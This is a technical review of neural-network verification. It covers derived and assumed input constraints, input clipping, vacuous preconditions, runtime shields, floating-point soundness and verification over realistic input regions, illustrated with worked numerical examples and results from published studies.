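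A condition such as x1 ≥ 0 in the small network is an *assumed constraint*. The user adds it, and the proof covers only the inputs that satisfy it. A *derived constraint* is a condition that the solver has proved every counterexample must satisfy, so it narrows the search without changing the claim.

Let S be the set of inputs that meet the precondition, and let D be a condition that every counterexample in S satisfies. Discarding the inputs in S that violate D discards no counterexamples, so S contains a counterexample exactly when the remaining inputs include one. If the solver proves that they include none, it has proved the claim for all of S.

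In the small network, a ReLU is never smaller than its input, so h1 ≥ x1 + 0.1. On the full ball, h2 is at least 0.1. A counterexample to CR has a margin of at most 0, and therefore

10·(x1 + 0.1) + 2·0.1 − 1 ≤ 0

This simplifies to x1 ≤ −0.02. The verifier can discard every input with a larger x1, which is about two thirds of the ball. The rest still contains counterexamples, because the claim is false on the full ball. But if the user has assumed that x1 ≥ 0, no input can satisfy both conditions, so the claim is proved for the restricted set without further search.

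A derived constraint is tied to the postcondition it came from. Approximate classification robustness (ACR) requires a margin of at least 0.080 here when η = 0.52, and 0.405 when η = 0.6. The same steps then give these constraints:

| Property | Every counterexample in the ball has | What remains if x1 ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CR | x1 ≤ −0.02 | nothing, so the claim is proved |
| ACR with η = 0.52 | x1 < −0.012 | nothing, so the claim is proved |
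| ACR with η = 0.6 | x1 < 0.0205 | a thin strip that includes the counterexample (0, 0.3) |

If a solver reused the constraint for CR when checking ACR at 0.6, it would discard the real counterexample at (0, 0.3) and wrongly report that the property holds. A rounding error or a bug in the derivation could cause the same mistake.

### Clipping the input set

Branch and bound produces derived constraints as a by-product. For each case, the verifier computes a linear function of the inputs that is never larger than the margin. Where this function is positive, the claim is proved, so counterexamples can lie only where it is zero or negative. Earlier verifiers typically used the function only to decide whether the whole case was proved. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) also uses it to remove the inputs for which the claim is already proved.

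For the small network, one such function is 10·x1 + 2·x2 − 0.4. It equals the margin when both ReLUs are on and is never larger than the margin elsewhere. Every counterexample in the full ball therefore satisfies

10·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 0.4

The paper offers two ways to use this inequality. *Relaxed clipping* shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all of its inputs satisfying the inequality. To find the new limit for x1, the algorithm sets x2 to its lowest value, 0.3, which allows the largest x1, and gets x1 ≤ (0.4 − 0.6)/10 = −0.02. The same step for x2 gives x2 ≤ 0.95, which changes nothing because x2 is already at most 0.7. Each limit comes from a simple formula and the result is another box, so the verifier can quickly update the ranges of all the network's neurons.

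*Complete clipping* keeps the inequality itself and computes each neuron's range over the exact region. Suppose the network had another neuron with the input x1 + x2. The table shows how far each method would narrow its range.

| Method | Region searched | Share of the ball | Largest value of x1 + x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | the full ball | 100% | 0.95 |
| Relaxed clipping | the box with x1 ≤ −0.02 | 32.5% | 0.68 |
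| Complete clipping | the part with 10·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 0.4 | 22.5% | 0.60 |

To find the last value without a general-purpose solver, complete clipping adds a multiple of the constraint to the quantity it wants to bound. For any β that is at least 0, every input in the region satisfies

x1 + x2 ≤ x1 + x2 + β·(0.4 − 10·x1 − 2·x2)

because the bracket is not negative there. The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted sum, so its maximum over the original box is easy to compute. With β = 0, the maximum is 0.95. With β = 0.1, x1 cancels out and the maximum is 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.04 = 0.60. With β = 0.5, x2 cancels out and the maximum is 0.80.

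The best β is always either 0 or a value at which one input cancels out. For a network with n inputs, the algorithm sorts these values and finds the best one in time proportional to n log n. If there are several constraints, it adjusts their multipliers one at a time. This may not reach the best combination, but every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound, so stopping early affects only how tight the bound is.

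Speed matters because the verifier repeats this calculation for many neurons and cases. Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which they limited to ten steps per problem. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, with similar accuracy. To limit the work in large networks, they apply complete clipping only to the neurons that seem most likely to improve the final bound, and use relaxed clipping for everything else.

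Splits on ReLUs also provide constraints. In the case where h1 is on, every input satisfies x1 + 0.1 ≥ 0. In deeper layers, where a neuron's input isn't a linear function of the network's inputs, a linear bound on it gives a similar inequality. These constraints apply only to counterexamples in the current case, but the verifier examines the opposite case separately, so the claim as a whole is unchanged.

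### How much does clipping save?

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to α,β-CROWN and tested it on three competition benchmarks that are usually solved by splitting the input ranges: stability of a drone controller (lsnc), aircraft collision avoidance (acasxu) and networks used in computer systems (nn4sys). In the table, relaxed clipping includes a further improvement that splits a case before clipping, so that each half is clipped separately. The times are totals for all proved instances.

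| Benchmark | Measure | No clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | cases | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million |
| lsnc | time | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| acasxu | cases | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million |
| acasxu | time | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys | cases | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million |
| nn4sys | time | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest cases, but it reduced the time by much less. On lsnc, it cut the number of cases by 96% but the time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it left 7% fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long. The times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition, possibly on different hardware, so the comparison between the two kinds of clipping is more reliable.

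The benefit was clearer on problems that the verifier could not finish without clipping. One was to prove that a simulated drone is stable over a large region of positions and speeds. α,β-CROWN alone ran out of time after three days, while relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. For a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and almost 1.5 billion cases.

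Clipping also helped on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on ReLUs. Compared with the strongest earlier version of the tool, it raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100, where at most 168 could be true, and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet, where at most 157 could be true. These gains are modest because a single linear cut removes little from a ball with thousands of dimensions.

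### Carrying the output condition back to the input

Koller and colleagues derive constraints by a different route. They describe sets as *zonotopes*, which start from a centre and add multiples, between −1 and 1, of a fixed list of vectors. The full ball in the small network is

x1 = 0.05 + 0.2·b1

x2 = 0.5 + 0.2·b2

with b1 and b2 each between −1 and 1. As the set passes through the network, the verifier keeps the same b1 and b2 and adds a new variable for the error it makes at each unstable ReLU. Here h1 is the only one, and the margin becomes

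1.131 + 1.75·b1 + 0.4·b2 + 0.219·b3

where b3, also between −1 and 1, stands for the gap between the two straight lines around h1. A counterexample needs this to be at most 0. Even with b2 and b3 at −1, where they help most, b1 must be at most −0.293. Since b1 also determines x1, the condition on the output becomes a condition on the input: x1 ≤ −0.009.

The paper's title refers to this shared description. The input set and the output set are both projections, or shadows, of one higher-dimensional cube with coordinates b1, b2 and b3, so cutting the cube cuts both. The constraint here is slightly weaker than the −0.02 found earlier because the lower line for h1 has a slope of 0.875 instead of 1. In general, the verifier can repeat the step on the smaller set, where the approximation may be more accurate. If the set becomes empty, the claim is proved.

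Koller and colleagues tested their verifier with and without this refinement on two competition benchmarks, the aircraft networks (acasxu) and a set of sentence classifiers (safenlp). The average number of cases was calculated using only the instances that both versions solved.

| | acasxu, without | acasxu, with | safenlp, without | safenlp, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
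| Longest verification time | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
| Longest time per round | 0.119 s | 0.303 s | 0.054 s | 0.089 s |
| Claims proved | 138 | 138 | 298 | 311 |
| Counterexamples found | 47 | 47 | 575 | 652 |

The refinement removed 60% of the cases on acasxu and 65% on safenlp. Each round could take much longer, but the longest verification times still fell by 54% and 38%, respectively. On safenlp, the verifier also solved 90 more instances, 77 of them by finding counterexamples. This makes sense because discarding inputs already proved safe leaves a smaller set in which any counterexamples take up a larger share.

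## When does an input constraint weaken or empty the verified claim?

When an input constraint is assumed rather than derived, the claim is proved only for inputs that satisfy the constraint. The verifier is still sound, but how useful the claim is depends on which inputs the constraint excludes.

### What carries over between the two claims

Write P for the original precondition, C for the added constraint and Q for the postcondition. The two claims are:

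without C: for all x, if P(x), then Q(x)

with C: for all x, if P(x) and C(x), then Q(x)

The inputs that satisfy both P and C are a subset of those that satisfy P. A proof over a set covers every subset of it and nothing outside it, which gives the following rules:

| Result | Claim without C | Claim with C |
|---|---|---|
| Proof without C | true | true |
| Proof with C | undecided | true |
| Counterexample found with C | false | false |
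| Counterexample found without C | false | false if the input satisfies C, otherwise undecided |

Adding an input constraint weakens only proofs. A counterexample found under the constraint also satisfies P, so it refutes the claim with or without the constraint. An engineer who is only looking for faults can therefore add any constraint that speeds up the search, and every fault found will be real.

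To remove the condition C from a proof, the user has to prove the same postcondition for the inputs that satisfy P but not C. This is easy for a constraint such as x1 ≥ 0.05, because the remaining inputs form another box. It is harder if C sets a lower and an upper limit for each of 784 pixels. An input violates C if any pixel is below its lower limit or above its upper limit, so the remaining inputs may form up to 1,568 overlapping boxes.

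### Three constraints on the small network

The table shows how three constraints affect the claim of approximate classification robustness (ACR) with η = 0.6 on the ε-ball around (0.05, 0.5), where ε = 0.2.

| Constraint | Range of x1 in the ball | Lowest score for A | ACR at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.31 | false |
| Both inputs in [0, 1] | 0 to 0.25 | 0.55 | false |
| x1 ≥ 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.668 | proved |
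| x1 ≥ 0.3 | empty | none | proved |

For pixel brightnesses, the range [0, 1] removes only impossible images, so the classification robustness (CR) that it makes provable is a legitimate gain.

Suppose an engineer looks through some images, never sees x1 below 0.05, guesses that this always holds, and adds x1 ≥ 0.05 to the precondition. The lowest score is then 0.668, at (0.05, 0.3), where the margin is 1.5 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.7. The verifier correctly reports that ACR at 0.6 holds for the stated precondition, but the constraint excludes (0, 0.3), a valid image in the ball with a score of 0.55.

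Testing might not expose this mistake. The valid inputs that score below 0.6 form a small triangle near (0, 0.3), covering about 1% of the valid part of the ball. A test of fifty random valid inputs would miss it more than half the time. The guess removes 20% of the valid inputs, including the whole triangle.

If the constraint is x1 ≥ 0.3, no inputs are left, because x1 is at most 0.25 in the ball. The verifier finds no counterexample and reports a proof. It would also report a proof that the network always answers B, or that the score for A is always above 0.99. Each of these is a *vacuous claim*, true only because no input meets its precondition.

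### Checking for an empty precondition

To test whether a claim is vacuous, one can remove the postcondition and ask the solver for any input that meets the precondition. If the solver finds one, the claim is not vacuous. If it reports "unsatisfiable", no input meets the precondition, and any proof from it is worthless. For a box precondition, it is enough to check that no lower limit exceeds its upper limit. Linear conditions on the inputs need only a linear program, which is far easier to solve than the verification problem. The check must include the network only if the precondition refers to its neurons or outputs, for example by requiring a confidence level that the network never reaches.

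The check has to cover each ball separately. Many inputs in [0, 1] satisfy x1 ≥ 0.3, but with ε = 0.2, no point in a ball satisfies it if the centre has x1 below 0.1. In a test on a whole dataset, each of those balls would count as a success and raise the reported share of robust inputs.

Finding one input that satisfies the precondition doesn't show that the precondition is sensible. The constraint x1 ≥ 0.25 passes this check, yet it leaves only a single edge of the ball, which has no area. So it also helps to test the precondition on inputs that certainly occur, starting with the centre of the ball, (0.05, 0.5), which violates x1 ≥ 0.25 and only just satisfies x1 ≥ 0.05.

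Hardware and software engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. In 1997, researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported that about a fifth of the specifications for a new hardware design typically passed vacuously at the first attempt, and that these passes always revealed a real mistake. Some tools now check for vacuous passes automatically. Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, part of the manual for a program verifier, describes an option that tries to prove each rule a second time with an impossible goal. If that proof also succeeds, the original result is meaningless.

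Another approach is to examine which conditions a proof used. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* does this with *unsatisfiable cores*, which are sets of conditions that contradict each other. For the small network with x1 ≥ 0.3, the solver could return a core containing only x1 ≤ 0.25 and x1 ≥ 0.3. This core doesn't include the postcondition, so the precondition contradicts itself.

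### Input limits for a gliding drone

Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, wrote preconditions for a physical system. They simulated a centimetre-scale drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, which steers by shifting its centre of mass. A small network receives two velocities, the rate of rotation, the pitch angle, the horizontal position x5 and the height x6, and its output sets the shift. The drone should glide along the line x6 = −x5. One property requires it to pitch down whenever it is at least a distance y* above that line:

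if x6 ≥ −x5 + y*, then output ≥ 0.187

This precondition relates two inputs to each other, so the set of inputs it allows is not a box. Kessler and colleagues used Marabou, which accepts such relations, and noted that not every verifier in the annual competition could handle them.

The condition on x6 only determines when the rule applies. Excluding drones below the line does no harm, because they need a different rule. The specification also includes `validInput`, which assumes that each input the drone encounters will stay within its range in the training data. That data came from nine simulated flights, and no physical law keeps a real drone within their extremes. Both conditions have the same logical role in the precondition, so a verifier treats them the same way, even though the user has to justify only `validInput`.

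The proof succeeded for the ordinary network only with y* = 46. Networks trained for robustness or for the property itself needed a y* between 27 and 30. For the mirror-image rule, which applies below the line, all four networks needed y* = 42. Kessler and colleagues conclude that regions this wide are useless in real applications.

Some of these proofs may also be vacuous because no input meets their preconditions. In the training data, x5 runs from 0.48 to 41.7. If the greatest height in the data is 4.29, the highest starting point in another of the paper's experiments, then no input can be more than 45.99 above the line, and the precondition with y* = 46 is empty. The identical result of 42 for four differently trained networks is consistent with this, because the distance at which a precondition on the inputs becomes empty doesn't depend on the network. Using Marabou to search for an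 input that meets each precondition would show which ones are empty.

The other experiment used CORA, a tool that follows the drone and its controller together through time. CORA proved that the drone would be within 2 units of the line after 20 seconds with a network trained to resist perturbations, but not with the ordinary network. The starting height could be anywhere from 1.43 to 4.29, but the other five quantities had exact starting values. Kessler and colleagues fixed them because wider starting sets made the computed region grow until the program crashed. The proof is not vacuous, but it doesn't cover a drone released at a slightly different speed or angle.

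### Making a constraint true in use

A system can enforce a range by *clipping* its inputs, which means replacing any value outside the range with the nearest limit. If the small network's inputs are first clipped to [0, 1], every point in the full ball moves to or stays in the part where CR holds. The proof for that part therefore establishes CR on the whole ball for the clipping step and network together. For example, the network alone classifies the drifted sensor reading (−0.1, 0.5) as B, but clipping changes the reading to (0, 0.5), which the system classifies as A with a score of 0.646.

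This argument works only if clipping moves every input into the set that the proof covers. Raising x1 to at least 0.3 satisfies the third constraint above, but it moves every input out of the ball, and the vacuous proof covers no inputs outside it.

Clipping also discards information, which can cause wrong answers. Raising x1 to at least 0.05 makes ACR at 0.6 true of the combined system, because (0, 0.3) becomes (0.05, 0.3), but the network can no longer distinguish the two images. If negative readings are possible and the correct class at (−0.25, 0.5) is B, the network alone classifies it correctly, but clipping to [0, 1] changes the input to (0, 0.5), which the network classifies as A.

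The system can instead reject inputs that break the constraint and return no class. The proof then shows that every input in the ball gets either the right treatment or no answer. This is safe if something else can handle the rejected inputs, but a bad constraint makes the system less useful. With x1 ≥ 0.05, it rejects a fifth of the valid part of the ball, and with x1 ≥ 0.3, it rejects everything.

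For a system that moves, engineers can sometimes prove that the constraint will always hold. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) takes the constraint from a mathematical model of the system around the network. In its simplest example, a position p must stay above 0, and the network chooses a velocity v for the next time step of length T. The claim to verify is:

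if p > 0, then p + T·v > 0

The precondition is that the position is safe now, and the postcondition is that it will be safe after the step. So if the system starts in a safe position, each step makes the precondition true for the next. The constraint no longer needs a separate assumption, though the result still depends on the model of the car's movement.

### Monitoring the assumption

When nobody can guarantee a constraint in advance, the system can check it during operation. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) called the evidence from proofs that assume a constraint "conditional" and proposed guards that detect inputs outside the proved conditions and trigger a fail-safe action. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes two common responses. The system can hand control to a simpler, verified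 controller, or it can keep the original controller and block or change its unsafe actions.

Pagetti (2023) describes a plan to replace a lookup table for aircraft collision avoidance with neural networks, which would reduce the memory needed from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. Parts of the table would remain as a backup where the networks don't reproduce it well, and storing them would use some of the memory saved.

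A range on an input is easy to monitor, but some assumptions concern things that no sensor measures directly, such as the amount of noise in the readings. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine the estimates. If a proof needs two independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.9, the probability that both hold is 0.81. In simulations of a car on a hill and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors predicted safety failures better than the individual ones. Ruchkin and colleagues also warn against assumptions that are too strict. If a proof assumes noiseless sensors, a monitor on a real vehicle would raise the alarm almost constantly.

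### A robot that checks whether its proof applies

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a monitored system for robots controlled by large pretrained models, which are far too big to verify. The large model only interprets images and instructions, and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as laser measurements of the distance to obstacles, and chooses the robot's action.

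The verification covers only the small network. Its precondition is that every number from the large model lies between −1 and 1, which is guaranteed because the large model's last step is a function whose output cannot leave that range. The safety result therefore doesn't depend on the large model representing the scene correctly.

Before deployment, a program divides the small network's possible inputs into a certified region and the rest. During operation, the robot carries out any action chosen for an input in the certified region. For any other input, a separate component called a *shield* checks the proposed action and replaces it with a safe one if necessary. The table shows the simulation results, with "violations" given as percentages without and with the shield.

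| Task | Inputs certified | Violations | Actions replaced | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.09% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0.0% | 0.12% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0.0% | 1.13% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0.0% | 0.74% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The shield removed every violation, usually with a small drop in performance. But with the off-the-shelf model, the share of completed tasks fell by 12 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the drops as small. That version also had more of its inputs certified than the other indoor version, yet the shield replaced about nine times as many of its actions. This can happen because the certified share weights all inputs equally, while a robot encounters some inputs far more often than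 others.

On a physical robot, the shielded system had no collisions in 18 runs, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without the shield. It completed 61.1% of its tasks both with and without the shield. Eighteen runs are too few to establish a very low collision rate. The guarantee also assumes correctly calibrated sensors, because the monitor checks the sensor reading, not the actual distance to the wall.

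The certification is statistical. It aims for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region, by volume, is unsafe, and the robot carries out actions from that region unchecked. An earlier system, described in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024), closed this gap in one of its two tests by using Marabou to recheck every region that the statistical method had classed as safe. The system treated a region as unsafe if Marabou found a counterexample. Rechecking took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per network. The researchers skipped it in the other test, a robot navigation task, to save time.

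The 2024 experiments also measured how much computation the monitor saves. In a simple navigation game, checking every action with the shield was 31–40 times slower than running the network alone. Using the shield only outside the proved region reduced the slowdown to 13–22 times. For the robot, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times.

Checking whether an input lies in the proved region takes time too. The game had about 60,000 small unsafe regions on average, so the researchers merged them into fewer, larger ones. Merging can add safe inputs to an unsafe region, which makes the shield check some actions unnecessarily. Treating an unproved input as proved, however, would break the guarantee.

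### Constraints in the wrong units

A correct constraint can become a bad guess if the system changes the inputs before they reach the network. Many systems *normalise* their inputs, which means shifting and rescaling them. Suppose the first pixel of an image has brightness r, between 0 and 1, and the system computes

x1 = (r − 0.1)/0.5

The network then receives values from −0.2 to 1.8. If the user still writes 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, the precondition excludes every image with r below 0.1 or above 0.6. For example, r = 0.05 gives x1 = −0.1. If x2 is 0.5, the network outputs B, even though the image is valid and the input is in the ball. ε also changes meaning, since 0.2 in the network's units is a change of only 0.1 in brightness.

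Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch between real quantities and the network's numbers the *embedding gap*. They divide the full proof into three parts. The first establishes a property of the network, and a verifier normally supplies only this part. The second shows that the property still holds after the conversion of inputs and outputs, and the third shows that the surrounding program then behaves correctly.

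Leaving out normalisation may not be practical for the drone. Its pitch angle spans 0.86 units in the data and its horizontal position about 41, so a single ε in the original units could be large for one and negligible for the other. CORA did not support normalisation, so Kessler and colleagues added the conversion to the network as extra layers. The user can then write the precondition in the original units, and the tool analyses the conversion together with the network.

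### Whole pixel values

Most digital images store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, which the system divides by 255. As with the Yes/No input encoded as 0 and 1, a proof for the whole box remains valid, but a counterexample may fall between two possible values. In the small network, 0.3 is 76.5/255, so (0, 0.3) is not a possible image. The nearest possible image in the ball is (0, 77/255), and its score is 0.551, so a possible image does violate ACR at 0.6.

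The difference matters more when ε is small. If ε is below 1/255 (about 0.004), the ball around a stored image contains no other stored image. CR for real images then only requires the network to classify that one image correctly, while the verifier tries to prove much more. The example command in Vehicle's tutorial uses ε = 0.005, which lets each pixel change by one step.

Rounding can also move an input out of the verified set. Suppose a disturbance changes the light reaching a camera, and the camera then rounds the result. A brightness of 0.25, at the edge of the ball, equals 63.75/255. The camera stores it as 64/255, or about 0.251, which is outside the ball. The user can allow for this by increasing ε by half a rounding step, about 0.002. In the small network, this lowers the smallest margin on the valid set from 0.2 to 0.196, so CR still holds.

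### Rounding inside the network

Deployed networks round because they use *floating-point arithmetic*, which stores a limited number of digits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a deployed network can receive only inputs that its number format can represent. The proof covers these inputs because they are a subset of the verified ones, but it applies only to the function that was verified, and rounding makes the deployed network compute a slightly different function.

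A network's output can depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers, which varies with the hardware and software. Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on networks designed to misbehave only in certain computing environments. Every configuration wrongly verified at least two of the networks. The verifiers' bounds were valid for exact arithmetic but did not cover every output the deployed networks could produce.

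*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studied a certifier that limits how fast the margin can change and calculates exactly. For three normally trained image classifiers, a search found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. It found none for stored test images at the distances people normally use. When the weights had been deliberately manipulated, the search refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at these usual distances, using pairs of images that both had whole pixel values. The manipulated networks were almost as accurate as the originals, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

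To solve this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the ball and requires a correspondingly larger margin. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It certified slightly fewer images on most datasets and noticeably fewer on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss.

The verification competition accounts for rounding in counterexamples but not in proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers now run the network on each submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment and accept it only if the computed output violates the property.

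For the small network, the smallest margin on the valid set is 0.2, and single-precision rounding changes the result by only about a ten-millionth, so CR is safe from rounding. If a threshold were set exactly at the lowest score, however, even the smallest error could push the deployed network's score below it.

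## How much do proofs over realistic inputs cover?

An ε-ball around a photograph consists mostly of images with random speckle that a camera is very unlikely to produce. The mismatch with realistic inputs is greater for text. A language classifier converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. Flinkow and colleagues point out in their 2025 framework that the ε-ball around one embedding may not contain the embedding of any other valid sentence. Many users therefore try to restrict the proof to realistic inputs.

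The restriction to realistic inputs is an assumed constraint, which users have to approximate from data. They can fit boxes to known variations of an input or train a model that generates inputs. They can also keep the input set unchanged and accept more than one answer as correct.

Suppose that the small network's real inputs near (0.05, 0.5) all lie on the line x2 = 0.7 − 4·x1, with x1 between 0 and 0.1. On this line, the margin is 1 + 2·x1, so the lowest score for A is 0.73, at (0, 0.7). The smallest box around the line, with x1 from 0 to 0.1 and x2 from 0.3 to 0.7, also contains (0, 0.3), where the score is 0.55. Approximate classification robustness (ACR) at 0.6 therefore holds for every real input but not on the whole box.

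### Boxes fitted to variations of a sentence

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, fitted boxes for two small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is a robot, and the other medical questions. For each training sentence, they generated variations by adding typing errors, moving or deleting words, or rephrasing the whole sentence. They embedded the sentence and its variations as lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contained them all.

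To make the boxes tighter, they first rotated the coordinates to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most. In the small example, a box rotated to lie along the line would contain only the line. They then used the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box, which is classification robustness (CR) with a box instead of the ball.

The table shows the share of regions proved by ERAN, a fast incomplete verifier, and the share of newly generated sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions.

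| Regions | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Balls, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| One box around the whole class | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |
| Boxes fitted to variations | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

For the balls and the single large box, the share of new sentences contained falls as the proof rate rises. The smallest balls have by far the best proof rate, but on the medical data they contain only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. In 30 dimensions, making ε ten times smaller makes a ball's volume 10^30 times smaller, which explains how a region can be easy to prove and contain almost no sentences.

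The fitted boxes did better than balls with ε = 0.05 on both measures. On robot questions, the boxes and balls had nearly the same average volume, so the gain there comes mainly from the boxes' shape. On the medical data, the boxes were on average 200 times larger than the balls but still much easier to verify.

Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the proof rates further, to 11.7% of the fitted boxes for robot questions and 61.6% for medical ones. Training on the worst inputs that an attack could find inside such boxes raised the rates to 45.1% and 82.2%, compared with 41.9% and 66.2% for training on ordinary ε-balls.

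### What do the proved boxes contain?

The coverage figures in the table count a sentence even if the proof failed for the box around it, so the 47.7% is not the share of sentences that a proof covers. Casadio and colleagues report that share for a later experiment, in which they used the language model Vicuna to write the rephrasings and Marabou to do the proofs.

| Data and training | Boxes proved | Sentences inside proved boxes |
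|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, accuracy only | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Robot questions, trained on the boxes | 21.9% | 21.7% |
| Medical, accuracy only | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Medical, trained on the boxes | 73.5% | 70.6% |

Here the two shares rise together and are almost equal. This may result from how the experiment measured coverage. Casadio and colleagues call the test sentences unseen, but define them with the same formula as the variations used to build the boxes. A box contains every variation used to build it, so if the two sets overlap heavily, coverage follows the proof rate almost automatically. The figures would then be weak evidence about coverage of questions that users word in ways the generators did not produce.

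A proved box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. The proof then guarantees that the classifier wrongly gives that sentence the same label as the others in the box. With the best network for robot questions, this happened in 3 of the roughly 744 proved boxes (0.4%), or 0.09% of all 3,400 boxes. One of the sentences was "You a chump", a variation of an insult that has nothing to do with robots. The medical boxes had no such cases.

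These rates probably leave out some errors, because they count only sentences derived from the other class. A variation of a genuine robot question can also lose its meaning. For example, Vicuna rephrased a question about whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Such a sentence counts towards coverage rather than the error rate. Two people checked a sample of 50 rephrasings from the robot data. One judged that 20% no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% didn't, but they often disagreed about which ones.

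For the networks trained on the boxes in the second table, a filter removed any variation whose embedding pointed in a very different direction from the original's. This raised the proof rate, but the filter relies on the embedding, so it cannot detect a sentence that the embedding has misplaced.

How much an error matters depends on what the boxes describe. If they describe questions that the chatbot must not answer freely, a harmless sentence that falls inside one leads to an unnecessary refusal. If they describe safe questions, the network can be proved to treat a dangerous question inside one as safe.

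### A generator in front of the network

Fitted boxes need a list of variations for each input. Fijalkow (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, instead proposed defining robustness over all examples a generative model can produce. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, turned a similar idea into a procedure that works with existing verifiers.

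Their main generator is part of a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. Toledo and colleagues connect the decoder's output to the input of the network they want to check, and the verifier treats the two as one network. If G is the decoder and N the original network, the claim becomes:

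for all z in Z, if P(G(z)), then Q(N(G(z)))

P and Q are the original precondition and postcondition, and Z is a box of decoder inputs. If the verifier finds a counterexample z, running the decoder on z gives the image.

For the small network, a generator with one input t between −1 and 1 can produce exactly the line of real inputs:

x1 = 0.05 − 0.05·t

x2 = 0.5 + 0.2·t

The margin is then 1.1 − 0.1·t, which is at least 1, so ACR holds at 0.6 and even at 0.7.

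The proof holds only for inputs that the generator can produce. The generator in this example is perfect, unlike a trained one. A decoder with two inputs produces at most a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of Fashion-MNIST images. A real photograph will almost never lie exactly on that surface, even if it was in the training data, so the proof, taken literally, may not cover any real photographs.

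One remedy is to require robustness in a small ball around every generated input. In the small network, a change of up to 0.05 in each coordinate lowers the margin by at most 12 · 0.05 = 0.6, so the margin stays at or above 0.4 and CR holds within 0.05 per coordinate of every point on the line. For images, this remedy makes every pixel a separate input again, which gives up much of the advantage of using a generator.

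The limits on Z also exclude some possible decoder inputs. Autoencoders usually treat each decoder input as a draw from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, but the verifier needs finite limits. In their main experiment, Toledo and colleagues allowed each input to vary by three standard deviations in either direction. These limits cover 99.5% of the distribution for that decoder, which has two inputs, but would cover only 25% for their largest generators, which have 512.

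### What did the generator change?

The main experiment used a small Fashion-MNIST classifier and 20 properties with no ε-ball. One property required that whenever the network classifies an image as a sneaker, it ranks sandal above shirt. None of the three verifiers proved any property over all inputs. With the decoder in front of the classifier, the verifier nnenum proved 25 problems. Each property was run five times, so these proofs may concern as few as five properties.

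Counterexamples were rarer and more realistic with the decoder. One attack found 85 violations in 100 runs without the decoder and 71 with it. The attacks' counterexamples looked like noise until the decoder was added, after which many resembled boots, trousers or sandals.

Toledo and colleagues also scored each counterexample by how well a larger autoencoder could reconstruct it. The median score rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6. But counterexamples from the decoder tended to score higher than real test images, so smooth, simple images probably score high as well as realistic ones.

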